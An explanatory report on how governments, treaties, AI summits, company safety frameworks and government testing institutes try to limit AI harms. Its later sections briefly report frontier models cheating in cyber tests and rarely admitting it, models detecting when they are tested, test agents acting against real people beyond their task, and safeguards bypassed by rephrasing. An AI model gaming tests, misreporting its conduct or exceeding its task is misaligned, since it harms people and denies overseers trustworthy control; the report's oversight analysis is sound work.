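# How governments, treaties and regulators try to limit the harms of AI

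## Who can set limits on AI, and with what powers

AI governance means making and enforcing rules for how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most binding rules come from national governments and, in Europe, the European Union. International activity picked up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within two years, the United Nations advisory body on AI (2024) reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* that dozens of forums were discussing hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles. Most of these are voluntary.

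### The harms, and why some cross borders

Most efforts to limit AI's harms address four kinds. Criminals or terrorists may use AI to break into computer systems or to develop a biological weapon. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code terminal, may escape human control. Companies and officials may violate people's rights, for example by using software that discriminates against some job applicants. Armed forces may let machines choose whom to attack.

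The evidence on AI's risks is uneven. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio contributed to the 2026 edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as those on jobs, according to the think tank IISD. The experts were unsure how much AI raises the real-world risk of biological weapons, because anyone trying to produce one still faces practical barriers, Inside Privacy reports. They were also concerned that AI agents give people less chance to step in before a failure does damage. The extreme case is loss of control, in which one or more systems operate beyond anyone's control and regaining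 it may be very difficult, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

National law can deal with some of these harms. When hiring software discriminates, for example, the employer, the applicant and the court are usually in the same country. National law is less able to deal with cyberattacks, which can come from abroad. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and announced that it would soon publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies and governments anywhere could then run and alter the model on their own machines, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi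 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Once people abroad have copied a model's weights, neither its developer nor the developer's government can recall them.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the country that adopts it, because both AI products and the effects of misuse cross borders. A largely Chinese group with a co-lead from Cambridge reached much the same view in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The argument is strongest for models with published weights, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a user abroad, and its government can order it to.

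### Who can compel whom

National governments hold the widest powers. They can pass laws, send inspectors, fine companies and ban exports. These powers normally reach only people and companies that are on their territory or do business there, but Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, describe two ways to extend them. A government can restrict exports at a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, or it can regulate a market so large that its rules spill over into other countries, known as the "Brussels Effect" when the market is the EU.

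US export controls on AI chips show the limits of such measures. The research group Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that smugglers moved chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The controls also generally don't stop Chinese customers from renting chips in data centres elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's study of smuggling.

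A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information from companies, order changes or impose penalties. It has only the powers that a statute gives it, and its staff and budget limit how far it can use them. The EU AI Act, for example, makes the European Commission the regulator of general-purpose AI models. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, because they could test Kimi K3 and publish the results but could not order Moonshot to change anything.

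Intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), are founded by a treaty or similar document. They deal with states and can reach companies only indirectly. Their powers depend on what their members have agreed to. IAEA inspectors, for example, can visit nuclear sites, sometimes at short notice, because governments have consented. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions on AI, but these are only recommendations. The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them.

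Little existing United Nations law deals with AI by name. The UN advisory body found 29 documents that dealt specifically with AI, none of them binding. It also found 27 instruments in particular fields that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, but someone would first have to work out what they mean for AI.

Governments also work through informal coalitions such as the G7, the G20 and BRICS. These cannot compel even their own members, but they can act quickly because, as Maas and Villalobos point out, the members of a small group often agree on much already. However, they leave out most of the world. The UN body looked at seven initiatives outside the UN system, including the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the declarations from the first two AI summits. Seven countries, all of them G7 members, had joined every initiative, while 118 had joined none.

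Standards bodies have the least formal power. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards, which specify how to build, test or manage something. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it or a customer refuses to buy without it. These requirements are common enough that companies care a great deal about what the standards contain.

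### From a signature to a law

A binding rule is one that the law requires those it covers to follow. A company or government that abandons a voluntary commitment risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. Maas and Villalobos argue that voluntary norms can still influence behavior, attract participants, and serve as a stopgap when negotiations on stricter rules have stalled. A binding rule may have little effect if nobody checks compliance.

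Between states, the usual form of a binding rule is a treaty, and a treaty takes effect in stages:

1. The negotiators adopt a text, by voting on it or initialling it, for example.
2. Governments sign. Where the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind them, though it does create a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.
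3. Each state ratifies, which is the act by which it agrees to be bound. In many countries the parliament has to approve first.
4. The treaty enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. Only then does it bind the states that have ratified it.
5. Those states bring their own law into line. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of national law directly. In others, Britain among them, parliament must pass a statute.

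News reports tend to cover a treaty only up to the second stage. The legal commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 36* warns against calling a state that has consented to be bound a "signatory", because a signature usually has to be ratified. The same convention shows how long the fourth stage can last. The General Assembly adopted it in 1997, but it needed 35 states to consent and did not enter into force until 2014.

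The last stage matters more for AI than for many other fields because treaties place duties on states, while private companies build nearly all the leading models. A treaty's duties don't bind a developer until national law imposes them. A state that declines to ratify a treaty is not bound by it, however many others do.

### What the rules try to measure

Many of the rules target frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The models that meet this definition change every few months, and officials need something they can measure to apply a law. Some laws therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, in its comparison of US and Chinese models, puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

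A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and only those active at each step are counted. Tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is 3.4 × 10²⁴.

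Compute is an appealing basis for legal thresholds because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a rough measure of capability and becomes less accurate over time. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. Yet it scores 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while the original GPT-4 scores 126. A legal threshold just below GPT-4's training compute would catch the older, weaker model and miss the newer one.

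Compute has also become harder for outsiders to estimate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration for several of their largest systems. Epoch AI can sometimes estimate compute from the hardware instead. When it can't, it may infer compute from the model's test scores, but a regulator would learn little more about capability from that estimate than from the scores themselves.

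The alternative is to test the model itself. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI used, among other tests, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A successful attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result supports few conclusions beyond small, weakly defended networks. Evaluators also need access to the model, which the developer often controls. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests.

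### Two countries and a few companies

Rules on frontier AI matter most where the developers and the chips are. Most of both are in the United States, with China a clear second. In 2025, US developers released 50 of the models that Epoch AI lists as notable, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers 5, according to Stanford HAI. Companies released more than 90% of that year's notable models, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from China's Alibaba.

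How far China trails the United States in AI depends on the date and the test. By Epoch AI's index, every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models followed seven months later on average. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in one set of coding tests, Axios reported, but was well behind in the government cyber tests. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported at the end of November that the gap might grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

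The gap in chips is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip.

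A rule that both the United States and China enforced would cover nearly all frontier AI development. But these two governments would also give up the most by accepting limits, and each fears that the other would use a pause to get ahead.

### Five things an international body can do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international AI body could perform, and Maas and Villalobos list seven models for such an institution. Both lists include joint research and wider access to AI, which have more to do with spreading benefits than limiting harm. Five functions matter most for limiting harm.

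| Function | What the body does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Establishes what scientists know about a risk and where they disagree | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Set standards | Writes down what safe practice requires | The International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Coordinate | Brings national policies closer together | The regular conferences of the UN climate convention |
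| Verify | Checks whether the parties keep their word | The IAEA's nuclear inspections |
| Enforce | Makes a breach costly | UN Security Council sanctions |

The first three can begin without a treaty, but the last two generally need one, at least for states, because a state has to accept an obligation before anyone can check compliance or punish a breach. People the United Nations advisory body consulted in 2024 made this point, and added that nobody had yet made the case for setting up such functions for AI as a technology.

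The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an AI agency, does much more verification than enforcement, though people often confuse the two. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that export controls on nuclear technology are run by states and by arrangements between them, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An AI agency that wanted to keep chips from a country that broke the rules would likewise depend on the governments of the countries that make and sell the chips.

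In 2023, Ho and colleagues matched their functions to existing bodies. They listed several organisations that were building consensus on AI and two, ISO and IEC, that were writing standards, but none that monitored compliance. The only control on inputs they found was on chip and chipmaking exports to China, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted. They expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, but thought the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

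## The AI summits and the promises made at them

Since November 2023, governments and AI companies have met at four international summits on AI. No treaty created the series, and it has no permanent staff. Each host chooses the theme, sends the invitations and leads the drafting. The summits' declarations and pledges are not legally binding, but at one summit, companies from several continents agreed for the first time to set limits on the risks they would accept, and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

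### From safety to opportunity

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its aim was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

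The signatories' promises were modest compared with that warning. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home, accepting that countries' approaches might differ. Their only deadline was to meet again in 2024. The declaration also opens with AI's benefits and asks countries to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

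Four leading developers also agreed at Bletchley to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given Britain's new testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

South Korea and Britain ran the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, signed the main declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as goals. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes*, ministers met on the second day and set out to develop proposals on severe AI risks with companies, researchers and civil society, for discussion before the next summit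 in France. The summit also led to a network of government testing institutes.

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the final statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The statement's priorities include wider access to AI, competitive markets, jobs and AI's energy use. On safety, it praises the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. It contains none of the proposals on severe risks that the ministers in Seoul had wanted to prepare.

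The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. Britain said it agreed with much of it but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and more coverage of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to tell what the government objected to in the statement. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States.

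The United States gave no official reason, the Law Gazette reported, but its vice-president, JD Vance, set out the administration's general view in a speech at the summit. He said too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'*. The two governments seem to have had nearly opposite objections, since Britain wanted the statement to say more about governance and security, while the United States was wary of international rules in general.

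India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration has seven themes, among them access to computing resources, economic growth, skills and energy efficiency. Under the theme closest to safety, "Secure & Trusted AI", it recognises the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that allow innovation, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). It contains no warning about catastrophic harm like the one in the Bletchley Declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration included no concrete commitments.

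This time the United States signed the declaration, as did China and every other member of the G7, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The American position on international rules had not softened. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He welcomed the change of theme from safety to action to impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic. He also announced programmes to help other countries buy American AI. There was little in the declaration for Washington to object to, because it stresses national sovereignty and describes its initiatives as voluntary. Britain also signed, although the text is no clearer on global governance than the one it had refused to sign in Paris.

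In New Delhi, companies made two new promises, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls safety commitments. They promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments study its effects on work, and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultures. A model that works badly in Hindi or Swahili can do harm, but neither promise covers what a company should do when a model becomes dangerous, which had been the main subject in Seoul.

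Switzerland plans to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed.

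The full text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would manage severe risks, by the start of the summit in France. The framework had to cover four steps:

1. The company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explains how it chose them.
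3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better security for its weights.
4. It states what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The fourth step is the strongest promise companies have made at any of the summits, but they set the thresholds themselves. They are supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the result. A company that sets its thresholds very high can keep this promise and still release a dangerous model. The commitments also let companies change their approach later if they explain why in public, and let them withhold details that are commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would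 increase risk.

### Did the companies keep their word?

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the 16 original signatories on their records as of the deadline, 10 February 2025. None got better than a B- and six got an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

More companies published safety frameworks later, and by the end of 2025 twelve had done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung also signed but are not among the twelve or the six.

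Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, also scored the twelve published frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the criteria on risk governance, another scored the rest, and two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

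Those numbers are low partly because the standard is high. AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades. The researchers therefore calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, and got 51%. Most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices their competitors already use.

Companies scored worst on the central part of the Seoul promise, defining how much risk they would tolerate. Every company scored below 25%, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a company with such a framework had broken its promise.

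xAI shows how easily a threshold can disappear. Its draft framework contained specific limits on capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in cyber tests. In August it published the final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's test results, although it had undertaken to share such results.

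Their scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had acted on eight promises they made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. The Seoul commitments repeat nearly all of these, including testing by outsiders, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images, so the study is also a partial check on whether companies kept their Seoul promises.

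Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple did not sign until July 2024. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

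A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and they had mostly not promised to publish proof. The score of 17% therefore shows that the public cannot check whether companies protect their weights, not that 11 companies leave them unprotected. Wang and colleagues attribute this problem to the design of the commitments, which created no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

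The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and survey answers from the five companies that responded. The table shows each company's overall grade, its grade for safety frameworks and its record on the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework published | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
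|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |

More than two years after Seoul, Z.ai and Mistral still had not published the document they had promised, and they received the same grades as the two companies that never signed.

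The reviewers found that the companies at the top of the table, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, an exception that the Seoul text does not include. A company that went ahead with a model above its own threshold because a rival had one would break the fourth step, unless it first changed the threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

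The companies reason that a developer that stops while others carry on will lose money and influence, and that the dangerous model may appear anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each would do so only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that nobody has defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

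The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, so it is not a neutral observer. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It also cannot verify what companies report about themselves. Its rankings still agree with those of Stelling and colleagues at the top, where Anthropic is first and OpenAI second, but they differ lower down because the methods differ. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains firmer written commitments, while the institute's wider review puts Google DeepMind clearly ahead.

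### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit may be a scientific review. Governments at the summit backed a "State of the Science" report, led by Yoshua Bengio, to gather the latest research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. This became the International AI Safety Report, which had an interim version before the Seoul summit, a first full edition before Paris and a second before New Delhi.

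Independent experts write the report and decide what goes into it. A panel nominated by governments and international organisations advises them. The report describes evidence and possible responses but does not recommend particular policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

The 2026 edition concludes that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limits. Getting a model to produce harmful material has become harder, but users can sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The experts suggest several layers of protection, so that a failure in one does not lead to harm. They also warn that some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes it easier for a dangerous capability to go unnoticed before release. Models with published weights are harder to safeguard because users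 can remove the protections.

These findings matter for the Seoul commitments because a company can promise to stay below a threshold only if it can measure how close a model is to it and how well its safeguards work. If tests are unreliable, a company may break its promise without knowing it.

### Were the summits worth holding?

The most common criticism is that signatories face no consequences for ignoring their promises. The Seoul commitments contain no penalties and do not appoint anyone to check compliance, so non-profits and academics do it, relying mostly on what companies choose to publish.

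Another weakness is that the host controls the agenda. In Seoul, ministers asked for proposals on severe risks, but a government with different priorities hosted the next summit, and its final statement left the proposals out. A permanent organisation would have had staff whose job was to put them back on the agenda.

However, critics disagree about what the agenda should have been. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green call the Paris meeting a missed opportunity for global governance but welcome its move away from Bletchley's focus on existential threats. Many poorer countries also had more to gain from talks about access to AI than about frontier models, which they do not build. Twenty-eight countries agreed to the Bletchley declaration, and many more agreed to the Paris and New Delhi texts, which committed them to less on safety.

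The case for the summits is that they were quick and inexpensive. The first was held less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the Seoul commitments gave companies under nine months to publish their safety frameworks. By comparison, the UN Watercourses Convention took 17 years to enter into force. The Bletchley process also led the United States and China to endorse the same declaration on catastrophic risk, gave Britain an occasion to launch the first AI safety institute, and started a scientific report that governments still use.

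The summits also deserve some credit for the safety frameworks, though it is hard to say how much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, and nine other companies followed. Some might have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem about the White House commitments, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed its behaviour or promised what it was already doing.

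Lawmakers have since given the frameworks some legal force. Stelling and colleagues report that California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. This supports the argument that a voluntary pledge can prepare the way for law, since legislators could build on a type of document that companies already knew how to write. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, which suggests that the pledge alone had not been enough to get them to do so.

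## Government institutes that test AI models

Government testing institutes can examine AI models directly, sometimes before anyone else outside the developer can. Other outside researchers have to judge companies' safety pledges mostly from what the companies publish. The institutes measure what a model can do, look for ways around its safeguards, and pass the results to the developer and other parts of government. They cannot license a model, order a company to change it, or fine anyone.

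Britain and the United States run the two institutes with the closest ties to the leading developers. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 as a directorate of the science ministry. No law requires companies to show the institute their models, and giving it the power to compel them would take new legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

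The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). President Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Under all three names, the centre has depended on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

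### How the testers get a model

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson called them "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

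The agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers often hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what the model can do separately from what it refuses to do. If the public version refuses to help with a cyberattack, that reveals little about how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

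UK AISI relies on similar goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave as a further reason "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model.

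The White House then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days. Britain's access to frontier models before release therefore depends on the developer and the developer's government, neither of which Britain controls.

### What they test and what they publish

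Much of the published work concerns cyberattacks, as in the two institutes' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. UK AISI also studies how models behave during tests. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models in a set of cyber tests had broken the rules, and that few admitted it when questioned (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

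The American centre has worked with Scale AI on a chemistry test called DualChem. It has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making compounds, where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop also reports that the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and that models usually answered even questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

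Scale keeps the questions secret because developers could otherwise train models on them, which would raise scores without making the models safer. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. Canada's institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details, such as biological or cyber datasets and ways of breaking a model's safeguards.

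In the United States, the limits on publication have also been political. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter to the White House objecting to the pause, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out after this letter, so the pause did not stop every publication, but Kimi K3 is also a Chinese model. A report on an American model would better show that CAISI can publish findings its own government or its partners might not welcome.

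Testing can also do harm. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

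### Who can hold up a release

Neither institute can. The nearest thing to a waiting period in the United States comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and it too is voluntary. The order works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may submit such a model to the government for classified tests of its cyber abilities.
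3. The government has up to 30 days to test it. An earlier draft allowed 90, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation.
4. The developer can then release the model to other trusted partners.

The order puts the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the tests, and gives the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, only a consultative role. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order does not settle what happens if the testers and the developer disagree when the 30 days end. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it might face legal or financial retaliation.

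The administration settled the details of the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. An official would not say what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

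Other parts of the US government have restricted releases. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, a model that can find security flaws in software, and Fable 5, its public version. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip about a gap in the models' safeguards, not on a test by CAISI. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group that the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

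CAISI, a US government centre, has years of practice in testing models, but a bad result there does not trigger a delay of the model. The Commerce Department can impose a delay without a result from CAISI.

### The international network

Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The founders built on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit and chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) says members might share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves each member free to keep them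 private.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) quotes the institute's description of the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

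The new name narrowed the network's stated purpose. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the founders wanted to suggest ways of reducing the risks of AI as well as study them, while the later emphasis is on measuring capabilities and risks in ways that members can compare. But all ten members stayed, and common testing methods had been one of the network's four areas from the start. The network had no authority over companies before or after the change.

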